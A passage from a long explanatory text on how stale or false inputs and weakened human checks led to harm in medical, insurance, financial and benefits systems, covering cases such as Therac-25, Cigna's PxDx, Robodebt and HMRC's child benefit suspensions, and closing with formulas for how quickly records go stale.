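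The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The screen showed that the patient had received 6 units of radiation out of 202, because the beam had overwhelmed the dose sensors and made them read low. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to continue, and the beam hit the patient again. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations gave a possible dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 prescribed. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

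Her typing speed made the accident more likely, because a slower typist would not have finished the edit within eight seconds. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, had to practise before he could edit fast enough to reproduce the fault at will. An engineer from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the edit had to be fast.

### How the Therac-20's fuses hid the error

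An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same programming error but injured nobody, because independent circuits stopped the beam from coming on when the error occurred. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that the Therac-20's fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week, and that the machine then worked normally for months. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings.

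Each of those blown fuses had caught an error, but nobody had reason to see this before the Tyler accidents. A good safeguard can make the software behind it look more reliable than it is. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25 but left out some of the hardware that had protected patients from errors in those routines. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that software is safe because people have used it extensively in another machine.

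AECL decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware safeguards because the computer could control and monitor the equipment. Leveson and Turner write that companies were increasingly deciding that such backups weren't worth the expense, or trusting software more than hardware. Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about AECL's management, so it is unclear how much the expense influenced its decision.

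AECL's 1983 safety analysis would not have revealed the danger, because it excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion and gave no justification for the figure. Any safeguard looks hard to justify against a risk that small, but the estimate, like the council manager's 0.3 percent, left out the most important errors.

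The company had also made data entry faster but less safe. Operators did not have to retype the whole prescription after a mistake, and a later change let them confirm an entry by pressing the return key. The final repair plan, in July 1987, required operators to re-enter every setting after any interruption related to the dose. It also added a circuit that could shut down the beam independently of the software.

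By then a different software fault had caused another overdose, at Yakima in Washington state. An AECL manager said the changes the company had planned after Tyler, but not yet installed, would have prevented it. This is a strong argument for independent safeguards, because they can stop errors that nobody has found yet.

### Copied notes and entries in the wrong chart

A hospital's AI tool might have to summarise hundreds of pages that different people wrote over many years, sometimes by copying earlier pages. The problems in its inputs are usually less obvious than two settings that contradict each other.

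Many record systems let a doctor start today's note from a copy of the last one. This saves retyping a long history, but it also copies anything that has since become false. Suppose Ms Marsh's penicillin allergy has been copied through five hospital notes, the latest from last week, although nobody has asked her about it since 1994. A tool that looks for recent evidence will find the allergy in last week's note. A simple check on the record's age won't show that it is stale, because copying has given it a new date.

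Copying notes forward also makes one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose a note is three times as likely to mention a patient's allergy if she is still allergic as if she isn't. Five independent notes that mention it would multiply the odds that she is still allergic by 3⁵, or 243, but five copies of one note should multiply them by only 3. If a model's input doesn't show where each sentence came from, the model has no sound basis for choosing between the two figures.

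A doctor with two files open might type one patient's diabetes diagnosis into the other's notes. An AI tool that reads the second patient's file may then list diabetes among their conditions, and software that selects people for screening may send them an invitation. The file might contain signs of the mistake, such as normal blood sugar results and no diabetes drugs, but a tool that only summarises may never compare these with the diagnosis. If someone saves the summary, the error is then in another record that later systems may read.

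### The Annie summary

In London, an AI-written summary led to a letter inviting a healthy man in his mid-twenties to diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes (Nolan, 2025, *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*). At a routine blood test the day after the letter arrived, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his notes with him.

One patient's record contained a false summary marked as generated by Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis around the time of the entry, but the summary did not mention this. It described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses. It gave the document's source as "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

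Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, called it a one-off human error. He said a member of staff who summarises medical documents had spotted the mistakes and started correcting them, but was distracted and saved the original version. He also said Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before anyone files it. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions.

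On Noble's account, the human check failed at an unusual point, after the reviewer had noticed that the summary was wrong, so automation bias was not the cause. The software still let the reviewer file the uncorrected draft. A system that required reviewers to confirm each new diagnosis separately would have been less vulnerable to a distraction. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

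Nobody has published the document that Annie processed, so the original cause is uncertain. If the document was the letter about tonsillitis, the tool made a severe processing error. The invented address looks like placeholder text, so someone may instead have put a sample document into the system, which would be an input error. Either way, the summary was already a false record when it presumably triggered the screening letter. The patient was the independent source who exposed it, and he was young, healthy and confident enough to ask for his full records.

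Information can also fail to reach the doctor. Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) reports one patient's complaint that their GP had several times not seen what they entered into Anima's triage system, so things were missed. This single complaint concerns a different Anima product and does not show whether the software lost the information or the doctor did not open it.

### Cigna's PxDx reviews

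American health insurers can also refuse a claim without opening the patient's file. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had reduced this review to almost nothing.

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system checks whether a test or treatment is on the company's list of accepted matches for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for refusal, and a doctor signs off a batch of refusals electronically. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Cigna adopted the system more than a decade before the report. As former employees describe it, PxDx is a lookup table, not AI.

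Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna's dashboards that year allowed four minutes for an ordinary request for advance approval, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group. At four minutes each, the refusals would have taken about 20,000 hours. Some of Cigna's doctors had complained that even four minutes was too short to do the job well.

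Cigna wanted such a quick review because the usual process was expensive. Former executives said processing a refusal in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had paid many small claims instead. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. If a proper review had cost $200 each time, the refusals would have lost money, so they could save money only if staff spent almost no time on them.

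Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the reviews happen after treatment. A spokesperson repeated to Becker's, a health-industry news outlet, that the system lets Cigna pay automatically when a claim has the correct codes. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, was unconvinced, because the company had been paying all these claims before PxDx. The Hospitalist reported that two members sued Cigna in California over the process in 2023.

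Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show a previously documented deficiency, even though doctors use a blood test to document one. An outside reviewer finally read his medical record and ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

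Missing evidence clearly affected his case. PxDx did not use his medical record, and his first appeal failed because the record lacked an earlier test result. His case does not show how many of the other 300,000 refusals were wrong, or how many would have changed with a fuller record. Some tests on Cigna's list may well have been unnecessary.

Appeals are a poor way to find out how many refusals were wrong. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal, which would be 15,000 of the 300,000. If half of them won, Cigna would reverse 2.5 percent of its refusals, and a manager could report that 97.5 percent had stood, although that figure would mostly reflect how few people appealed. If the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, another 142,500 people would have paid bills they did not owe. The true number would probably be lower, because people with strong cases are more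 likely to appeal.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, began a pilot of AI reviews in January 2026. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and uses a different technology company in each state. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue it until the end of 2031.

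The software receives much more information than PxDx does. For 15 treatments, including steroid injections for back pain, doctors upload their reasons and supporting documents to an online portal (Knowles, 2026, *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*). If the AI would refuse the treatment, a clinician at the technology company must review the decision manually. Doctors can also treat the patient without first submitting a request. The technology company then asks for the medical documents and reviews the claim before Medicare pays (congress.wiki, 2026, *Record*).

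CMS says doctors should get an answer within 72 hours. The policy director of Washington's state medical association told Knowles that some patients had waited four weeks or longer, and that elderly patients can deteriorate quickly in that time. These waiting times don't measure how long a clinician spends on a refusal, so they can't be compared with Cigna's 1.2 seconds.

Early results from Texas suggest that the clinician's review matters a great deal. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62 percent of requests were approved at first, and 84 percent after physicians reviewed the rest. Of every 100 requests, physicians therefore approved about 22 of the 38 that initially failed, or 58 percent. If they had signed refusals in batches, those 22 requests would not have been approved.

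The figures do not show why the physicians disagreed. The AI may have misjudged complete files, which would call for better software, or the physicians may have received documents that were missing the first time, which would call for better records. Missing paperwork does not obviously explain why Medicare refused to cover a steroid injection for Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old from Seattle with a painful back condition. His doctors sent more documentation with a second request and then asked a third time, but Medicare still refused. He was outraged to learn that the decision had come from AI. If the company followed the rules, a clinician had also reviewed each refusal.

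A formal appeal is harder to make than a new request. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an appeal is available only after the doctor has performed the treatment and submitted a claim. Patients who cannot afford to risk the bill may therefore never appeal, and those who don't will be missing from the appeal statistics. In June, a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for appeal rates, decision times, approval and refusal numbers, and the five most common reasons for dismissing a request. The reasons would be especially useful because they could show how often requests fail for lack of a document.

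CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it is committed to timely, accurate and transparent decisions and will take corrective action where needed. One argument for the pilot is that unnecessary procedures can harm patients as well as cost money. An official advisory commission estimated that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit, and CMS says it chose treatments for the pilot that doctors often overuse or that have a history of fraud, waste or abuse.

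But the reviewers are not as independent as the council would want its checkers to be. CMS's rules let a company earn a payment for each review that leads to a denied claim, although they also adjust payments for quality. DLA Piper notes that auditors on contingency fees have previously caused denials and a large backlog of Medicare appeals.

Automation made it practical for Cigna, through PxDx, and traditional Medicare, through WISeR, to question far more claims. Cigna used to pay many of these claims without reviewing them, and Medicare seldom required advance approval, so neither case was simply one of automating a task and then dropping the human check. Human reviewers had a new job, protecting patients from wrong refusals, and Cigna's doctors reportedly had about a second per claim to do it.

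### Monitoring after hospitals install AI

Someone in Texas counted how often a physician disagreed with the first answer, but many hospitals make no such comparison once a tool is in use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 systematic review, cites a national sample in which 58.1 percent of US hospitals monitored their AI after installing it in 2024. Most of the hospitals that did so could not continuously detect drift, a gradual change in a tool's data or performance. 47.4 percent of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment.

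*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of reviews, concludes that clinician oversight after launch exists but is incompletely specified and unevenly practised. This is more believable than Yesil's claim, in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (2026), that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". He bases this on a narrower review, in which none of the 12 studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. That does not show that oversight ended, because a paper about building a tool can easily leave out what the hospital did later.

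*Validation is not enough* notes that hospitals often need days or weeks to confirm which patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and so whether a sepsis alert was right. They can see much sooner whether fields are blank, whether data is arriving late and how often alerts fire. These signals could reveal a broken link to the laboratory within hours, but not Ms Marsh's copied allergy, which is in the right field and dated last week.

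An overall completion rate can also hide missing inputs. The systematic review describes a voice-based monitoring system that completed 94 percent of its questions about daily activities but under 10 percent of those about treatments. A hospital that looked only at the overall rate could miss that the system was collecting little information about treatments.

Few studies measure whether AI tools help patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Hospitals therefore have little evidence for deciding which human checks they can do without, though the lack of evaluations doesn't show that the other devices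 are harmful.

### Rules on human review

Some rules already require a person to review the output. According to Nolan, Annie's registration as a low-risk medical device in Britain means that a clinician must review what it produces before it enters the patient's record. State insurance laws require a doctor to review medical refusals. Neither requirement prevented the cases above, because a practice can file the wrong version and a doctor can sign without reading. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamp software's output would struggle to comply with the state's law, under which they should be objective and flexible in each case.

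Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and they must consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who saw only a pair of codes could hardly meet that standard. The law covers only state-regulated insurance, so it does not apply to WISeR, and it cannot ensure that the medical history is up to date.

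Once the European Union's AI Act rules for high-risk medical devices take effect, manufacturers will have to design systems that people can oversee, and to monitor how those systems perform in use. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes that this monitoring should cover changes in the input data and how often physicians override the algorithm. An override rate near zero could mean that the tool is excellent or that physicians are not checking its recommendations. A hospital could find out which by having a second doctor examine a random sample of the accepted recommendations, with the patient available to answer questions.

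## Finance and public payments: prices, news and income records

A false input can move prices in a financial market within minutes, so the failure is easier to trace than in a hospital, which may never find out that an old record caused a software error. Errors in public payments take longer to surface, and the person who loses the money often has to find the error and prove it.

### The United Airlines story

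On 8 September 2008, shares in UAL, the parent company of United Airlines, fell by as much as 76 percent after investors read that it had filed for bankruptcy. The filing dated from 2002. Columbia Journalism Review's *Everything Old Is New Again* (2008) traces the report to an old Chicago Tribune article on the website of a Florida newspaper, the Sun-Sentinel.

Google's *Update on United Airlines story* (2008) reports that late on Saturday night its crawler, which reads websites for the search engine, found a new link to the article in the Sun-Sentinel's list of popular business stories. The only date the crawler found with the article was 7 September 2008, so Google News indexed the six-year-old story as new.

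The article then did no harm for about 33 hours. On Monday a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a newsletter that covers the bonds of troubled companies, found it during a routine search for "bankruptcy 2008". The newsletter's publisher, Richard Lehmann, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* that the reporter had trusted the date, and that the page also carried current news about Hurricane Ike. The reporter's headline reached Bloomberg terminals at 10:53 a.m. Eastern time, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and Nasdaq halted trading in UAL shares at about 11:07. UAL lost more than a billion dollars in market value in those 14 minutes.

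The article was a stale record with a fresh date, like the allergy entry that doctors kept copying into Ms Marsh's notes. Reading it would have exposed the mistake, because it described the events of 2002 and the readers' comments below it were dated that year. Out-Law News reported the Tribune company as saying that apparently nobody who passed the story along had read it.

There is no sign that anyone had removed a check to save time. Google's crawler relied on the newspaper's page, the reporter relied on the search result, and investors relied on Bloomberg, so three apparent sources all came from one undated article. The automation was a simple program that looked for a date, and a person decided to send out the headline.

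Google removed the article once it learned of the mistake. Freed (2008) reported in *Site posts old story on bankrupt United* that the shares recovered only part of their loss that day and ended it down by a larger percentage than other airlines' shares. Anyone who sold near the bottom lost money because of a false report.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order was for about $444 billion of shares.

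The Financial Conduct Authority, one of Citigroup's two British regulators, fined the firm and explained in its *Final Notice* (2024) why the trader did not notice the error. One box on the screen normally showed the total value, which was the number of units multiplied by the index price. That morning the price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price. The box therefore showed −58,000,000, and the trader saw the 58 million they expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

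The missing feed also weakened a warning. The system was supposed to warn traders when a basket exceeded $100 million. It did so here, but instead of the amount, the warning contained a note that the total could not be found because of a lack of market data. The warning was at the bottom of a list of 711, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click.

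Some of the controls worked. Hard stops on individual shares removed $248 billion of the order. A final confirmation box correctly showed that the rest was worth about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK". Citigroup's trading software rejected another $7 billion and, once selling had begun, suspended orders worth $163 billion. The software was also designed to spread the sales over the day, which limited the damage. By the time the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4 percent within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

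The most important missing control was a hard stop on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank had never introduced it in London. The regulators don't say why, but they do explain how another control became weaker. Citigroup's software suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the limit from 5 to 15 percent because the pandemic had made markets so volatile. That was sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed the limit again until after the error, and by 2022 it was itself something like a stale record. A 5 percent limit would have suspended more of the orders.

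The team that was supposed to monitor these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and read the newswires to find out why. Another team's monitoring system filtered out most of the alerts, and that team emailed its warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader found the error by looking at a separate risk system, which showed the bank $800 million short when it should have been more than $1 billion long. This figure was the most useful evidence on the screens that morning because it came from the trades themselves and not from the order form.

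At Citigroup, a person entered the wrong number, and conventional trading software, not AI, acted on it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) criticises the bank more strongly than the other regulator did, because supervisors and Citigroup's own auditors had repeatedly found weaknesses in its trading controls since 2018. An outside review also found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not follow an order through all of them. The two fines totalled £61.6 million.

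The bank made its main repairs within two weeks. It cut the price limit back to 5 percent, lowered the hard stop for an order in a single share from $2 billion to $250 million, and added a hard stop for baskets above $4 billion. The basket limit would have blocked the whole order, but it is still about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. Someone who typed 500,000 units by mistake would create a $3.8 billion basket, which would pass this limit and leave the bank relying on its other controls.

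### Zillow's pricing staff

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. It usually started from its Zestimate, a model's estimate of a home's current value. Pricing analysts adjusted that figure, and other models forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow could therefore lose money by misjudging either the current price or the price a few months later.

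Early in 2021 Zillow's models fell behind a fast-rising market. Because its offers were too low, Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter, fewer than it had planned. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed on behalf of investors who sued the company, alleges that managers then launched Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with a rival, and added fixed percentages to the offers that the models and analysts had produced. Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third.

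The complaint quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the system routinely overrode analysts with automatic additions of as much as 7 percent. A former analyst told the investors' lawyers that he could change other values in his pricing spreadsheet but not the addition. Another former employee estimated that the additions averaged 7 to 8 percent nationwide by July. Staff who complained that Zillow was paying too much were reportedly told that the model was working as intended. If these accounts are right, analysts could still correct a home's estimated value but no longer controlled the offer.

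These allegations come from the investors, who had a reason to emphasise a policy that Zillow had not disclosed. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington repeated them as background to its decision on whether investors could sue as a group, but did not rule on whether they were true. Zillow (2026) was still contesting that decision in an August brief to the Supreme Court.

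Zillow Group reported a write-down of about $304 million for the third quarter of 2021 and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth. The combined loss of up to $569 million on some 18,000 homes was roughly $30,000 a home. Zillow was then reportedly trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. At 7.5 percent of that average, the additions would also come to $30,000 a home, enough to account for the whole loss.

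That does not prove they caused it. Part of each addition may only have corrected an estimate that was too low. According to the complaint, Zillow had also cut contractors' rates, and many then turned down work, which left homes waiting for renovation while the market cooled. Analysts cited by Fortune (2022) thought instead that Zillow had believed its own inflated numbers. The company said it had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough for the business to be safe.

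No published figure divides the loss between old price data and bad forecasts. In a rising market, a model that lags makes a buyer offer too little. Zillow lost purchases this way early in 2021, but it made an unusually large profit on the homes it did buy. Lagging data can cause overpayment once price growth slows, because the model still reflects the earlier boom. So the old data probably did most of its harm indirectly, by leading managers to impose an upward correction that was too large and that analysts could not undo. One former analyst believed that this correction was itself a forecast of prices 60 to 90 days ahead, though he gave no specific basis. If he was right, the division between forecasting and management policy is less clear than either side suggests.

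Zillow used AI, including a neural network introduced for the Zestimate in June 2021, but the addition was ordinary arithmetic. Managers reportedly wanted it so that the company could buy more homes. Zillow did not fix the problem. It stopped making new purchases in October and announced in November that it would close the programme and lay off a quarter of its staff.

### Robodebt's income averaging

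Zillow lost its own shareholders' money. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used income figures wrongly, at the expense of people who had claimed benefits.

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their entitlement depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office recorded each person's total pay from an employer, often for a whole year. Robodebt's software compared the two records. If they didn't match and the person had not supplied other evidence, the software could divide the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights it covered.

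Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. For the other 13 she has no income and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights as A$1,000 each. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. On the averaged figures, she was entitled to only A$75:

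500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 75

The software calculates that the government overpaid her by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, and she receives a demand for A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

The annual total in this example is correct. Dividing it by 26 is a processing error, but the resulting false record of fortnightly income becomes the input to the debt calculation. Averaging gives the right answer for somebody with the same pay all year. It fails for people with irregular work, which is especially likely among people claiming unemployment benefits.

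Staff used to investigate such mismatches before raising a debt, and they could require an employer to supply payroll details. Under Robodebt the department largely stopped making those enquiries and asked benefit recipients to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips several years old. Some people never saw the letter because it went to an old address. The department had been reviewing about 20,000 cases a year, and by late 2016 it was sending as many as 20,000 letters a week.

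The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the government had pursued the scheme for its expected savings. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging of this kind did not fit the law. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Robodebt was simple automation, and a clerk with a calculator could have made the same error. The software let the government repeat it hundreds of thousands of times, and staff no longer made the phone calls that would have caught it.

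The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in court. By then it had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of that. In 2020 it agreed to refund what it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle a further claim. The refunds returned money people had never owed, so the total compensation of A$587 million is the better measure of what the government accepted it should pay for the harm.

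### Britain's child benefit suspensions

The United Kingdom pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the country to receive it, but someone who claims for a newborn may hear nothing more from the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), until the child is 16. If the family moves abroad without telling HMRC, the record goes stale and the payments continue. HMRC looked for these cases by comparing its records with the Home Office's international travel data. It was right to re-check old records, but the travel data was incomplete.

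The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains the gaps in the travel data. The data came mainly from the passenger details that airlines send before departure, so a parent who cancelled a trip could appear to have left the country. HMRC at first used only flight data, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry, through the Channel Tunnel or across the Irish land border could appear never to have returned. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish where somebody lived.

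In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff checked payroll tax records for signs that the person was still working in Britain before opening an enquiry. This removed 527 of the 4,183 cases they investigated. The payroll record is a good example of an independent source because it doesn't depend on how anyone travelled, and HMRC already held it.

When HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025, it dropped that check from the start of the process. It suspended a family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and then asked for proof of residence. By the end of October it had done this to 23,794 claimants.

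Officials gave two explanations for dropping the check. In *Child Benefit*, Tomlinson (2026), a Treasury minister, told Parliament that HMRC had removed it "to streamline the process" and had meant to test people's employment later, during the enquiry. HMRC told the National Audit Office that the main reason was staffing. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, so it went ahead with the expansion using temporary staff and judged the payroll check too complicated for them. The two explanations are compatible, but the second is more specific and more useful to other organisations. Nobody carried out a formal risk assessment of the change.

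HMRC said it did not use automated decision-making to suspend payments. The Home Office's software used simple data matching to compare the records, and HMRC staff then made each decision manually. However, the staff lacked the one piece of evidence that would most often have given them reason to stop.

The rapid expansion made the problem harder to notice in time. HMRC opened 268 enquiries in the week of 8 September and 5,240 in the week of 20 October, about twenty times as many. Claimants had a month to reply, so most of the evidence of a problem arrived after HMRC had sent thousands more letters. Calls from claimants rose from 4 percent of active enquiries in mid-September to 13 percent two weeks later, and HMRC opened more than 14,000 further enquiries after that. It tracked the number of ineligible claims and the money saved, but had no direct measure of the effect on eligible families.

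HMRC missed another change for a similar reason. The pilot had searched the last 12 months of travel data, but the expanded exercise searched five years, which nobody had planned. The share of claimants that the Home Office matched stayed about the same, so HMRC didn't notice the change until later. Some of the enquiries concerned children born after the period when their parent was supposedly abroad.

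The first counts of the errors were misleading. In January 2026, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that HMRC had found just under 5 percent of the suspended claimants ineligible, with 5,600 cases still open. In March HMRC told Parliament that checked data showed the exercise had been more effective, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers. According to the latest figures, in a letter from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases by 27 July, with around 100 still open. In the closed cases, it found that about 14,400 claimants (61 percent) were eligible, and so should never have lost their payments, and about 9,300 were ineligible.

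The early figure was low partly because eligible parents usually replied quickly, while people who had moved abroad often did not reply. According to HMRC's revised figures, only 8 percent of the cases it had closed by December were ineligible, compared with 41 percent of those it had closed by February. But slow replies don't explain the 17,000 restored claims in the January headline, because HMRC's revised count of eligible families has never been that high.

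The errors were worst in Northern Ireland, where people often travel through the Republic. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there and found that 744 of them (90 percent) were eligible.

Putting the payroll check back would not have prevented most of the wrong suspensions. A simplified version that HMRC introduced in late October cleared 5,327 people, about 37 percent of the 14,400. Roughly 9,000 eligible families would still have lost their payments, some because a parent was self-employed and so not in the payroll system. Even in the pilot, which used the full check, 39 percent of the people HMRC suspended were eligible. These figures are approximate because a few of the 14,400 may not have been entitled, as the simplified check favoured the claimant and HMRC also began to accept proof of eligibility by telephone.

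Still, a check that clears 22 percent of all cases is valuable. Under Deming's rule, it is worth doing if it costs less than about a fifth as much as a needless suspension, whose cost includes the letters, the phone calls and the family's weeks without money.

Suspending payments first probably did more harm than dropping the check. HMRC had kept this rule from the pilot, where the high share of ineligible claims seemed to justify it. HMRC also sent many parents travelling to continental Europe an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. In December, about 1,600 of the families it eventually confirmed as eligible were still waiting for that decision.

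HMRC backdated the payments and apologised. As of April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, which is very little relative to the disruption, but only people who could show financial loss or distress received it. The exercise also saved an estimated £60 million, less than half of the £128 million HMRC had expected for the first year. The National Audit Office did not want HMRC to stop using the travel data, and the 9,300 ineligible claims are a good reason to keep using it.

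When HMRC resumed its checks in March 2026, it restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail journeys, and excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to the Republic. It also gave claimants a month to reply before suspending payments. This should protect eligible parents whom no database can identify, if the letter reaches them. HMRC began with 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled each one.

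By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39 percent in the first round. If people who have left the country are again the slowest to reply, the final ineligible share will be higher.

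## Checking inputs again before they are used

A sensible interval between checks depends on how quickly the facts change. Checking every child benefit claim every week would be absurd, but if HMRC never checked, it would keep paying people for years after they moved abroad.

### How quickly records go stale

Suppose the buildings in a database change use at a steady rate of 2 percent a year. Each year about 2 percent of the entries that are still true become false, so the number of true entries shrinks in the same way as a decaying radioactive material. If λ (lambda) is the yearly rate of change and t is the age of a record in years, then

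P(record is stale) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. At seven years, the reported age of the imagery behind the Minab strike, the probability is 1 − e^(−0.14), or 13 percent. To keep it under 1 percent, somebody has to check each building about every six months.

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, studied the same problem for search engines, which keep copies of web pages that other people change without notice. If a search engine refreshes every copy at a fixed interval I, the average share of copies that are up to date is

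(1 − e^(−r)) / r, where r = λ × I

This is the average of e^(−λt) over the time between two refreshes. If refreshes come as often as changes (r = 1), 63 percent of the copies are up to date on average. Keeping 80 percent up to date takes about two refreshes for every change.

In the earlier example, analysts review 100,000 target sites by hand. At a 2 percent rate of change, about 2,900 entries would be wrong at any one time with twenty analysts, and about 10,900 with five.

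Cho and Garcia-Molina also worked out how to divide a limited number of refreshes among pages. Suppose one page changes nine times a day, another changes once, and the search engine can refresh only one of them each day. They roughly estimate that refreshing the page that changes once keeps the search engine's copy accurate for six more hours on average. Refreshing the other page adds only 40 minutes because it soon changes again. With five pages that change between one and five times a day and five refreshes to share among them, the best plan never refreshes the page that changes most often.

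Their calculations treat every out-of-date page as equally bad, which is wrong for a hospital. But the result does suggest that facts that change very fast should be checked again before they are used. For example, a doctor shouldn't rely on a stored blood pressure, however often someone updates it, when a nurse can measure it again before giving the drug.

Both formulas assume that changes happen at random and at a constant rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested this by visiting about 720,000 pages on 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes matched the prediction closely. They couldn't test it on pages that, like buildings, rarely changed.

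The assumption fails when many changes happen at once. If a large employer closes, hundreds of the council's income records become wrong on the same day, and checks scheduled using last year's average won't reach them for months. A war can make records of buildings wrong just as suddenly. The office then needs to recheck the affected records as soon as it hears the news.

An average can also hide very different rates. If one building in ten changes use at 20 percent a year and the rest never do, the average is still 2 percent. After seven years, 7.5 percent of all the entries are false, compared with the 13 percent that the formula predicts, but among the changeable buildings the figure is 75 percent. Li, Cline and Loguinov (2016), in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*, analyse how stale copies become when changes don't follow a Poisson process, but an organisation still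 has to measure its own rates first, which it can do by rechecking a random sample of records of known age.

### Time of check and time of use

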